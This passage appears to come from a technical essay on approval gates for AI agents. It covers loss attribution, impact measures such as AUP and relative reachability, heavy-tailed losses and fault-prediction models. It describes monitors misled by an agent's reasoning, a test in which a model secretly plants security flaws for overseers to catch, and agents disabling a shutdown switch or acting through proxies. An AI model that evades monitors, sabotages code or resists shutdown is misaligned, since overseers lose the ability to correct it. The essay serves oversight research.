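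The same reasoning can mislead a gate. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. That supports withholding the agent's explanations from the gate, as auto mode does. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents in the July report. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably catch such behaviour.

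### How much of the loss each step should carry

The PocketOS deletion required both a request and a token that allowed it. Railway would have refused the request without that token, and the token would have done no harm if it had stayed in its file. A gate that scores the two steps separately needs a rule for how much of the loss to count at each.

An approval system could count the full loss against both the permission grant and the deletion, because the loss would not have happened without both. Or it could divide the loss between them, for example with the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for sharing out a joint result. The Shapley value averages what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be counted. The grant adds nothing when it is counted first, because the loss requires both steps, and adds the whole loss when it is counted second. Its average is half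 the loss, as is the deletion's.

Suppose a gate stops any action with estimated harm above $10,000. An agent creates a token, and another program later uses it to delete an archive worth $15,000.

| Rule | Grant | Deletion | What the gate stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each step in full | $15,000 | $15,000 | Both steps |
| Divide the loss equally | $7,500 | $7,500 | Neither step |
| Charge each step's change in expected loss | $1,500 | $13,500 | The deletion |

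If the gate divides the loss between the two steps, it allows both and the archive disappears, although it would have stopped a single action that did the same damage. Larger losses can pass when they are divided among more steps. If a loss L requires *n* steps and each is assigned L/n, all of them pass once *n* is at least L/τ. With this threshold, a $500,000 loss would go through if it required 50 steps, and some agents make hundreds of tool calls in a task.

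It's also easy to find more contributors to a loss. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, while Abdelwahab points to the breadth of the token and the agent's misreading of its task. Both may be right. But dividing the loss among all these contributors would attribute only a fraction of it to the deletion request, even though stopping the request would have prevented all of it.

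Dividing a loss makes sense for compensation, where the shares have to add up to the total. But a gate controls whether a single action runs, and blocking any necessary step prevents the whole loss. Anthropic took a similar view after the July incidents, saying it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", even though an outside partner had built the test environments and many factors had contributed.

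Assigning the full loss to every step is flawed in a different way because it relies on hindsight. When an agent creates a token, nobody knows whether a deletion will follow. Almost any token could contribute to some large loss, so a gate that assigned each one its worst possible outcome would block nearly all of them.

The table's last row avoids both problems by counting how much each step changes the expected loss at the time it is taken. If the grant creates a 10% chance of the deletion, it raises the expected loss from zero to $1,500. The deletion then makes the full $15,000 loss certain, adding the other $13,500, so the two amounts sum to the actual loss. The grant gets a low estimate because the deletion is unlikely, not because another step shares the responsibility. This seems the best rule for a gate, although the 10% is a guess and real estimates would often be poor.

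The estimate for a grant also depends on whether a later gate will check the deletion. If that gate would stop 80% of such deletions, the chance of a loss falls from 10% to 2% and the estimate falls from $1,500 to $300. This reduction is justified only if the gate checks the deletion independently. Railway's interface ran any deletion that came with a valid token, so the estimate for the grant at PocketOS should not have been reduced.

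Even good estimates for single grants don't limit the total expected loss. A hundred tokens like the one in the example would each pass with an expected loss of $1,500, but their combined expected loss would be $150,000 if they put separate archives at risk.

Duplicate access causes another problem, and here dividing the loss works better. Suppose two tokens can each delete the same archive. Cancelling either one leaves the other, so a reviewer who measures what each token adds will find that neither adds much risk. Dividing the expected loss equally would assign half to each. A reviewer could also consider both tokens together and find that cancelling the pair removes the whole risk.

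## How formal impact measures handle delayed effects

To work out how much a step changes the expected loss, a gate has to compare what would happen if the agent acts with what would happen if it doesn't. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns to choose actions that earn numerical rewards, have studied this comparison for years. They use it in impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires.

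A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. An impact measure penalises change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for a step as

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the action, and s′ is the baseline, the state to compare it with. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how much that counts. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase because the detour costs little, but it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

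### What to compare with

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner, who eats it. With this baseline, several penalties led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the diner eating it would have counted as a change from the starting state.

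Comparing with doing nothing avoids this, since the diner eats the sushi either way. The comparison can start at two different times:

- A from-the-start comparison uses the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the task began.
- A step-by-step comparison uses the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. In a from-the-start comparison, the baseline contains a broken vase, so the agent is penalized for the intact vase at every later step. The agent can therefore do best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back to break, which researchers call offsetting. A step-by-step comparison penalizes the rescue only once, so the agent has no reason to undo it.

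But a step-by-step comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent itself puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, so little seems to have changed. When the vase breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, because the agent put it on the belt several steps earlier.

### The shutdown example

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an example that shows how much a penalty can miss. Their measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), compares what the agent could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after waiting for one step:

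Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each *i* is an auxiliary goal, meaning a goal other than the agent's task, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

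In the example, the agent will shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step. If the agent disables the switch immediately, it stays on forever and earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). Turner and colleagues value waiting at γ/(1−γ), the same series starting one step later. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore

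1/(1−γ) − γ/(1−γ) = 1

Comparing with actual shutdown, after which the agent earns nothing, would give a penalty of 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, this penalty is 100, while the other is 1.

The one-step penalty is so small because Qᵢ is calculated for the best possible play after the first step. An agent that waits can still disable the switch at the second step, so the calculation compares disabling it now with disabling it one step later, and the shutdown happens in neither case. Strictly, the agent is also on while it waits, and counting that point would reduce the penalty to zero.

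The same problem affects any delayed effect that the agent could still prevent at the next step. Just after an agent changes backups from nightly to monthly, it could easily change them back, so its abilities have hardly changed. Deleting the only copy of a file is penalized immediately because nothing can restore it. A one-step AUP penalty therefore resembles Magentic-UI's irreversibility labels and has the same weakness.

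Turner and colleagues tested several versions of AUP in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The one-step version disabled the switch unless the penalty was so heavy that the agent would never finish a task. A version that looked further ahead left the switch alone and also passed the other four tests.

### Inaction rollouts

The version that passed used inaction rollouts, which simulate what happens if the agent takes no further action. One rollout starts from the state after the action and the other from the baseline. In the shutdown example, the agent is still on at the end of the first rollout and off at the end of the second, so the penalty rises to the full 1/(1−γ).

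Turner and colleagues compared the rollouts at a single later point, the ninth step, which would miss any effect that appeared after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead combine all future steps into a "rollout value":

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Vₓ(sₖ), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₖ is the state *k* steps into the rollout from s. The letter *x* stands for some possible state of the world, such as one with an intact vase in a certain place, and Vₓ(sₖ) is how easily the agent could reach *x* from sₖ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss of rollout value across all the possible states:

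d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(RVₓ(s′) − RVₓ(s), 0)

where N is the number of states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it costs more. A simpler measure, which only asks whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives both the maximum penalty.

Suppose an action will break a vase after *n* steps, and the agent could fully reach state *x* until then but never afterwards. The rollout value of *x* is 1 − γⁿ with the action and 1 without it, so this state adds γⁿ to the formula's sum. With γ = 0.99, it adds 0.98 for a delay of two steps, 0.37 for 100 steps and 0.00004 for 1,000 steps.

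The sum has no end point, but discounting gives it a practical horizon that depends on the length of each step. In the backup example, the disk failed three weeks after the edit. The loss keeps 81% of its weight if each step is a day, but almost none if each step is a minute, because three weeks is then 30,240 steps.

### Choosing the horizon

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, identify window length as a basic problem for inaction rollouts, since a short window misses delayed effects. Turner and colleagues found that the exact length made no difference in their gridworlds as long as the rollout included the relevant event. But they knew exactly how those small worlds worked, including that the shutdown came after two steps. Nobody at Google or Microsoft knew that the dormant faults described earlier existed, or when they would cause an outage.

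A very long horizon causes a different problem, because small actions can change the distant future unpredictably. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger could eventually alter the weather, and with it which people are born. A measure that counted every such difference would penalise almost any action. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn that an agent in such a sensitive world will either do nothing or, if the designer reduces the penalty's weight, cause real harm that the measure can't distinguish from random change. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, so that disturbances unrelated to the agent average out. They knew of no working version of this idea.

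Limiting the horizon also has a theoretical basis. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no oversight method with finite computing power can certify that an arbitrary agent will stay safe forever. A verifier can efficiently check safety over a number of steps fixed in advance, but the proof doesn't establish what that number should be, and the guarantee doesn't cover harm that occurs after those steps.

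### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses another example with a vase to show that even a long rollout leaves a gap in the step-by-step comparison. An agent has to go to a shop, so it opens the front door of the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

The rollout predicts that the vase will break, so the agent receives a penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing it takes an extra step and brings no benefit. Under AUP, which penalises gains in ability as well as losses, closing the door could even incur a second penalty for saving the vase.

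A from-the-start comparison measures the outcome against one in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact. The agent keeps incurring a penalty for the broken vase, so it has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing from the start to avoid delayed side effects reliably. Their argument rests on this worked example, which none of the gridworlds in their experiments tested.

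| Comparison | Agent puts a vase on the belt | Agent opens the door | Agent rescues a vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, one step ahead | Little or no penalty | Little or no penalty | No reason to undo the rescue |
| Step by step, with rollouts | Penalty at once | Penalty at once, but no reason to close the door | No reason to undo the rescue |
| From the start | Penalty once the vase breaks | A reason to close the door | A reason to put the vase back |

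The drawback of comparing from the start is offsetting, where the agent undoes its own effects to return the world to its baseline. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back both do this, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them, though only the first is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest leaving this distinction to the task reward. If the agent earns points for as long as the rescued vase is intact, rather than only at the moment of rescue, it has no reason to put the vase back.

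Lindner and colleagues doubt that rewarding an agent for as long as a task's finished state lasts is enough to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent it may also lead the agent to accept other damage to keep earning the reward. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. An agent that earns points for as long as the finished state lasts also has a reason to resist being switched off.

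Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. If the plan covers both opening and closing the door, the agent has a reason to close it. Unwanted offsetting can still happen within the period, and the comparison still misses effects that appear afterward. But the compromise avoids pressure to reverse old changes, and reversing them can be especially harmful once other people have made decisions that depend on them.

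### When doing nothing is a poor assumption

An inaction rollout assumes that the agent takes one action and then stops. Lindner and colleagues object that this misjudges any plan whose steps depend on each other. In their example, an agent jumps, but the rollout leaves out its preparation for landing. Similarly, if a software agent took a server offline to update it, the server would never come back online in the rollout, so an approval gate using this forecast would raise a false alarm about routine maintenance.

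Lindner and colleagues propose simulating what the agent would actually do next. This would help with the server, but the estimate then depends on the agent finishing its plan. If the session crashes halfway through the update, the inaction rollout will have been the better forecast. Looking at both forecasts would be sensible for a risky first step.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that a car on a winding road will crash unless the driver steers. If the baseline is doing nothing, an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. For an approval gate, doing nothing means blocking the action, which could leave a database half converted to a new format. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative baseline proposed by Kosoy, in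 which the agent is compared with one that always delegates to a human.

### Larger worlds and language models

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) tests AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and a small disturbance can spread over many steps. The penalty used a one-step comparison without rollouts. On the task with the most random change, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of a similar agent trained without the penalty. On another task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects.

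Turner scored side effects by comparing the final patterns with those that would have existed if the agent had never acted. A one-step penalty reduced the damage measured this way, probably because a destroyed pattern is hard to restore. The result doesn't show that the penalty would catch effects that stay easy to prevent until they happen, such as the shutdown.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents. They replace the Q-values, which are impractical to compute for such agents, with scores from several weaker models that act as overseers. Each overseer *i* scores both the proposed action *a* and a cautious alternative a₀, and the penalty is the total difference:

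Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the action's usefulness according to the agent and Δ is a penalty weighted by λ. After each decision, the system adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is the harm it observed, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The system therefore becomes more cautious after harm and slightly less cautious after each harmless action.

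Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and on about half the problems it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed every solution, each seeing only four random files from the project.

| | Flawed solution accepted | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|
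| Always the cautious solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Overseers, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Overseers, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed very close to its targets but did not solve most of the extra problems that the thorough solutions would have. It also learned immediately whether each accepted solution had a flaw, whereas a company often wouldn't know for months.

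For delayed feedback, Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over T decisions is at most

α + (C + D)/T

where C depends on the initial settings and D is the longest delay, counted in decisions. They describe this as a modest cost, since D/T shrinks as T grows. But if an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and harm can take 100 days to appear, D is 100,000. The delay term then falls to one percentage point only after 10 million decisions, or about 27 years. This is a worst-case bound, and actual performance could be much better. But it also assumes that someone eventually traces the harm back to the decision. If the system records a dormant fault as harmless, it becomes less cautious.

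Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable feedback is often scarce and that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method also doesn't simulate the future, so any foresight has to come from the overseers' judgement.

Other recent work on language-model agents uses simpler ideas from the same research. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a system that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether a model will pay a stated price to avoid killing an animal it has been shown. Neither addresses harm that is easy to prevent at first and appears much later.

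### Using these ideas in an approval gate

Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is high. The penalty would then serve as the stakes estimate ŝ, and the agent would ask whenever ŝ exceeded the threshold τ.

Even without a simulator, a reviewer at such a gate can roughly compare acting with not acting under the same outside events. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a visitor who has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, and argue that the comparison should use the same visit in both futures, though they don't know how to do this precisely outside a simulation. For the backup edit, the reviewer could ask what would be different if a disk failed. They could find the answer, up to a month of lost work, without knowing when a disk will fail.

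The shutdown example also supports the earlier point that an action isn't safe just because someone could still undo it.

The open door example is a reason to compare the end of a task with its start. An agent might make a folder public so that a test can run, and forget to make it private again. Comparing permissions before and after the task would reveal this without any forecast. Offsetting is less of a concern here, because a gate doesn't normally reward the agent for a low score. But a gate that compared only the end with the start would give a low score to an agent that undid its own useful repair, so the gate should also check each action.

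The formulas are much harder to transfer. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The exact version of relative reachability also compares every pair of possible states. In their 2020 experiments, an exact version of a related method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. Gates for real software would need approximate forecasts, perhaps from language models.

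The penalties also measure change rather than harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized according to the mass of the plant's waste. The agent may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. To compare a penalty with a dollar threshold, someone would have to decide how bad each change is.

AUP and relative reachability can also miss harm that comes through other people, because they measure only what the agent itself can do. If an agent opens a folder to outside contractors, the contractors gain access but the agent's own abilities may stay the same. Naiff and Goel discuss a similar loophole, in which an agent penalized for gaining power creates a second agent or persuades a person to act for it. To assess permissions and messages, a gate would also have to measure how they change what other people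 and programs can do.

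## Why rare, very large losses are hard to put in an estimate

Most harmful software changes do little damage, but a few, like the one behind the Microsoft 365 outage, do a great deal. Losses are heavy-tailed when a few rare events account for much of the total. The expected loss then depends mostly on events that few companies have ever recorded, so it would be hard to estimate even with a gate that could trace every consequence of an action.

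### The Pareto distribution

A common model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution, which gives the chance that a loss L exceeds an amount x:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and the tail exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. If α is 2, losses above $10,000 are a hundredth as common as losses above $1,000. If α is 1, they are a tenth as common, and if α is 0.7, about a fifth.

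Losses between $1,000 and $10,000 are ten times as large as those between $100 and $1,000 but 10^α times as rare, so they add 10^(1−α) times as much to the average loss. The same ratio applies between each further tenfold band and the one before it.

When α is above 1, each band adds less than the one below it, and the average is αm/(α−1). With m = $100, the average is $200 for α = 2, $1,100 for α = 1.1 and $10,100 for α = 1.01. When α is exactly 1, every band adds the same amount, and since the bands never end, the average is infinite. When α is below 1, each band adds more than the one below it.

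Even a simple random quantity can have an infinite average. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the example of 1/U, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely. Any set of real records has a finite average, but when α is 1 or less, that average never settles down as records are added, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to move it again.

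Real losses have a limit, if only because the world's money is finite, so a modeller can cap the distribution of losses. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give misleading results.

### An invented example

Suppose that one software change in 1,000 causes an incident. Each incident costs between $100 and $1 billion, and α is 0.7. These figures are invented.

The median incident costs about $270, but the average is about $29,000. Only about 0.16% of incidents cost more than $1 million, but they account for about 88% of the average, because each tenfold cost band contributes about twice as much to it as the band below. The seven bands from $100 to $1 billion contribute in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the three bands above $1 million make up 112 of the 127 parts.

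On average, it takes more than 630,000 changes to produce one incident above $1 million. A company with 100,000 changes on record would have about 100 incidents and an 85% chance of never having seen one that large. In that case, the average in its records would typically be about $3,500 per incident, roughly an eighth of the true figure, even if it had recorded everything correctly.

The average also depends heavily on α and the cap:

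| α | Median incident | Average, $100 million cap | Average, $1 billion cap | Average, $10 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $400 | $100,000 | $320,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.6 | $320 | $38,000 | $94,000 | $240,000 |
| 0.7 | $270 | $14,000 | $29,000 | $58,000 |
| 1.0 | $200 | $1,400 | $1,600 | $1,800 |
| 1.3 | $170 | $430 | $430 | $430 |

With a $1 billion cap, lowering α from 1.3 to 0.5 roughly doubles the median but multiplies the average by more than 700. The cap hardly affects the average when α is 1.3, but when α is 0.5, raising the cap tenfold more than triples the average.

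The average also depends on what the cap means. The table assumes that losses above the cap never happen. A company could instead count each of them as exactly $1 billion, perhaps because it would be bankrupt by then. With α = 0.7, this would raise the average from $29,000 to about $42,000, although only about one incident in 80,000 would exceed the cap.

A company could try to measure α from its own incidents. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives a formula for the standard error, which is about α/√n for n incidents. With 100 incidents and a true α of 0.7, the company would typically get a 95% range of about 0.56 to 0.84. With a $1 billion cap, the average incident could cost from about $6,400 to $150,000 across that range. The real uncertainty would be greater, because this calculation assumes that losses follow a Pareto distribution exactly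 and that the company knows the cap.

### A threshold that never fires

At one incident per 1,000 changes and $29,000 per incident, the expected loss is about $29 per change. A gate with a $1,000 threshold and no other information would let every change through, even though a million such changes carry an expected loss of about $29 million. The gate would stop a change only if there were evidence that the change had at least a 3.4% chance of causing an incident, which is 34 times the usual rate.

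Scores on a short scale can hide rare, very large losses even more. Suppose a gate rates harm from 1 to 10, and each extra point stands for ten times the loss. Averaging the scores of many incidents then averages the logarithms of their losses. In the example, the average score would correspond to a loss of about $420, not $29,000.

One could reply that $1,000 is simply the wrong threshold, since the point of a gate is to prevent more harm than it costs. On this view, the gate should stop a change for review if

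s · E[L] > c

where E[L] is the expected loss from the change, s is the share of that loss a review would prevent, and c is the cost of the review. The threshold is then c/s. If a person's review costs $10 and prevents half the expected loss, the threshold should be $20, and the gate should stop every change in the example.

This is a better way to set a threshold than choosing an amount that sounds serious. It also strongly supports using cheap automated review. If a second model could prevent half the expected loss for 5 cents, the threshold would be 10 cents, which is below the expected loss per change for every α and cap in the table.

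But for more expensive reviews, the decision still depends on the uncertain average. If α is 1, the expected loss is about $1.60 per change, so a $10 review costs more than it saves. If α is 0.6, the expected loss is $94, and every change is worth reviewing. The company with 100 incidents could only narrow the expected loss to between about $6.40 and $150, so it couldn't tell whether to review every change or none.

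The company would also have to know s. Reviewers may be good at spotting ordinary mistakes but bad at spotting dormant faults in widely used systems. If they catch half of the changes that lead to losses below $1 million, but only a tenth of those that lead to larger ones, their review prevents about $4.30 of expected loss per change instead of $14.60, and is no longer worth $10. Measuring how often reviewers catch the worst changes would require many very large incidents, which the company doesn't have.

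Even a correct threshold can't separate changes that have the same estimate. Models trained on past incidents are one way to tell them apart.

### Percentiles and worst-case averages

A gate can also compare its threshold with the loss in a bad outcome instead of the average loss. It can use a high percentile, such as the 99th, which only 1% of outcomes exceed, or the mean loss within that worst share. In finance, these measures are called value at risk and expected shortfall, respectively.

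For a single change in the invented example, they give very different numbers:

| Worst share of outcomes | Percentile | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0 | $2,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2,700 | $290,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.9 million | $25 million |

The 99th percentile loss is zero because 99.9% of changes cause no incident. A gate that used this percentile would classify the change as harmless.

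Further into the tail, the percentile has an advantage because estimating it requires only a count of how many losses exceed a given amount. Whether the largest loss on record was $10 million or $1 billion doesn't affect the estimate. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on the ranking of losses, rather than their averages, whenever the mean might be infinite. The company would still need records of about 100,000 changes to have about ten examples beyond the 1-in-10,000 level, and about 10 million changes for the 1-in-a-million level.

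However, two changes can have the same percentile even if one could cost at most $5,000 and the other $1 billion. Their worst-case averages differ, but estimating those averages requires the sizes of the very largest losses. If the cap in the example rises to $10 billion, the 1-in-10,000 percentile stays at about $2,700 while the worst-case average doubles to about $580,000. With α at 1 or below and no cap, the worst-case average is infinite too.

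The worst-case average can also add less information than it seems to. The worst 1% of outcomes includes every incident, so its average is the expected loss of $29 divided by 0.01. A gate that used this average with a threshold 100 times as high would stop the same changes.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) suggests a way to check how much a decision depends on the probability below which events are ignored. In its example, planners decide how close to a fault line people may build, counting only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year. They then repeat the analysis with progressively lower cutoffs, such as 0.1% and 0.01%. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the rarest earthquakes don't matter much for the decision. If it keeps growing, no cutoff gives a stable answer. A company could test its review policy in the same way, although it would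 need a model to estimate losses too rare to appear in its records.

### Measured losses from breaches, cyber incidents and blackouts

The value of α for damage caused by AI agents is unknown, but researchers have measured it for some related kinds of loss. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) and *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) counted the personal records exposed in data breaches. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used more than 5,000 insurance claims to count how many organisations each cyber event affected. Clauset and colleagues counted the customers affected by blackouts, and *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured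 the energy lost when individual generating units failed.

Some of these papers report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1. The table converts them all to α.

| Source | Measure of size | Sample | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Records per breach, 2000–2008 | 956 breaches | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records per large breach, 2007–2015 | 619 breaches of over 50,000 records | 0.57, falling to 0.37 |
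| Henderson and colleagues | Organisations per cyber event, 2020–2024 | Over 150 events | 0.74 |
| Clauset and colleagues | Customers per US blackout, 1984–2002 | 211 blackouts, 59 of them in the fitted tail | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Energy lost per generator outage | 8 sets of outage records | 0.34 to 1.01 |

Studies of financial losses have found exponents similar to those for counts of records and customers. Chen and Wang cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. They also cite a study of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed systems, whose estimates for eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two of those were significantly below it, so an infinite mean is often plausible but not established.

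Wheatley and colleagues found that breaches of more than 50,000 records made up less than 10% of events but over 99% of records exposed. They also found evidence of a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, which was growing. Even with a maximum, an estimated average can be sensitive to the model's assumptions. With the tail exponent α fixed at 0.47 and a fixed maximum, the average large breach was 3.1 million records. Letting both change over time gave an average about twice as large for 2015.

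In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) dispute that breach sizes follow a power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution. They tested more than 20 distributions against 2,253 US breaches and rejected all except the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution can have a heavy tail, but its average is always finite. In their view, Maillart and Sornette found a power law because they looked only at the largest breaches, where the two distributions are indistinguishable.

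That explains why both distributions could fit, but not which one is right for very large losses. The lognormal fits less well above 1 million records, the range that matters most for the average. The two groups also disagree about the trend. Edwards and colleagues found no growth in breach sizes over ten years, while Wheatley and colleagues, who used different databases and included other countries, found that the tail was getting heavier.

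Clauset and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the blackout data, which fit a lognormal about as well as a power law. They conclude that telling the two distributions apart generally takes an extremely large dataset, although the two can give enormously different predictions for rarer events. In the invented example, a lognormal with the same median and 99th percentile as the Pareto distribution averages about $4,800 per incident instead of $29,000, and incidents above $100 million are about 1,000 times rarer under it.

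Henderson and colleagues also found a power law plausible but could not rule out a lognormal. They used the power law to estimate how often an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data would occur. Their average estimate was once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years across random resamples of their data. They consider the result encouraging for insurers, since natural disasters of similar cost are more frequent. The result is much less useful for setting a threshold, because an estimate of the annual loss could be wrong by several times. The number of victims is also an imperfect substitute for cost. An attack on the car-dealership software company CDK Global cost about $1 billion but ranked only seventh by victims.

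Estimates of blackout sizes disagree about whether the average is finite. Hartmann and colleagues report that earlier studies gave values equivalent to an α between about 0.3 and 1.0. Clauset and colleagues' estimate of 1.3 points to a finite average, though its margin of error includes 1. The choice of method may explain part of the difference. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) notes that a simple fit to all blackouts puts α between 0 and 1, while methods that concentrate on the largest ones clearly indicate a finite average. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found only moderate support for a power law in energy not supplied and total power lost, and less for the time taken to restore service.

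Both kinds of curve may be wrong. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) discusses simulations in which a failure either stays very small or spreads to a large part of the grid, with little in between. If software failures behaved like this, a company could record thousands of small incidents and learn almost nothing about the size of a large one.

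### Unbounded expected losses

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argues that uncertainty about how likely extreme outcomes are can make some expected losses unlimited, a result he calls the dismal theorem. He assumes that future economic growth follows a bell curve whose exact width is unknown. Estimating the width from a finite number of observations produces a forecast that gives extreme outcomes a higher probability than the bell curve itself does. He also assumes that each further loss hurts more, without limit, as people approach having nothing. The harm then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for a little more guaranteed consumption in the future.

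Adding a cap removes the infinity, but Weitzman points out that the result is still large and depends on a cap nobody knows how to choose. The invented example has the same problem. Weitzman makes an exception for cases with strong reason to believe that total damage is limited, such as a risk to one small part of a person's wealth. Many software changes probably qualify, because a company can't lose more than it owns, but the downstream loss also includes customers' losses that the company never pays for.

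Nordhaus replies that heavy tails alone don't produce an infinite expected loss. The theorem also assumes that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus considers unrealistic. That assumption would imply, for example, that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision.

He also objects that Weitzman's model contains no policies to choose between. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they would not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they were. This supports setting an approval gate's threshold by what a review would prevent. A company can ignore the part of the tail that its reviewers could never affect. But if a review might prevent a $1 billion loss, the company still has to estimate how likely that loss is.

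## Learning from past incidents which changes are risky

A company that can't review every change needs to know which ones are most likely to cause trouble. For more than 20 years, software engineers have tried to predict this using past faults. Their models score a change when its author submits it, so the score is a kind of stakes estimate. Researchers have compared some of these scores with what happened later.

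### From a known fault to a risk score

To train such a model, engineers need a list of past changes that introduced faults. Many researchers produce this list with the SZZ method (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005), which traces each repair back to the earlier changes that may have introduced the fault.

Engineers first find the commits that fixed bugs, either by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" or by linking commits to bug reports. For each fix, a program looks up which earlier commits added the lines that the fix removed. As *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) explains, the program then drops most commits made after the bug was reported. It labels the remaining commits "faulty" and all other commits "clean". For example, if a commit in January added a line that rounds prices incorrectly, and a fix in March replaced that line, the January commit is labeled faulty.

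Engineers then describe every change by facts such as its size, the number of files it touches, the author's experience with those files, and whether the files have caused trouble before. A common model, logistic regression, combines these facts x₁, x₂, … into a probability:

P(faulty) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Training fits the weights b₀, b₁, b₂, … to the labels of past changes. The model then scores each new change, and the company delays or reviews the ones with the highest scores. At best, the score estimates p_fault × p_trigger from the earlier formula for expected loss, but not L, the size of the loss.

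### Meta's risk score

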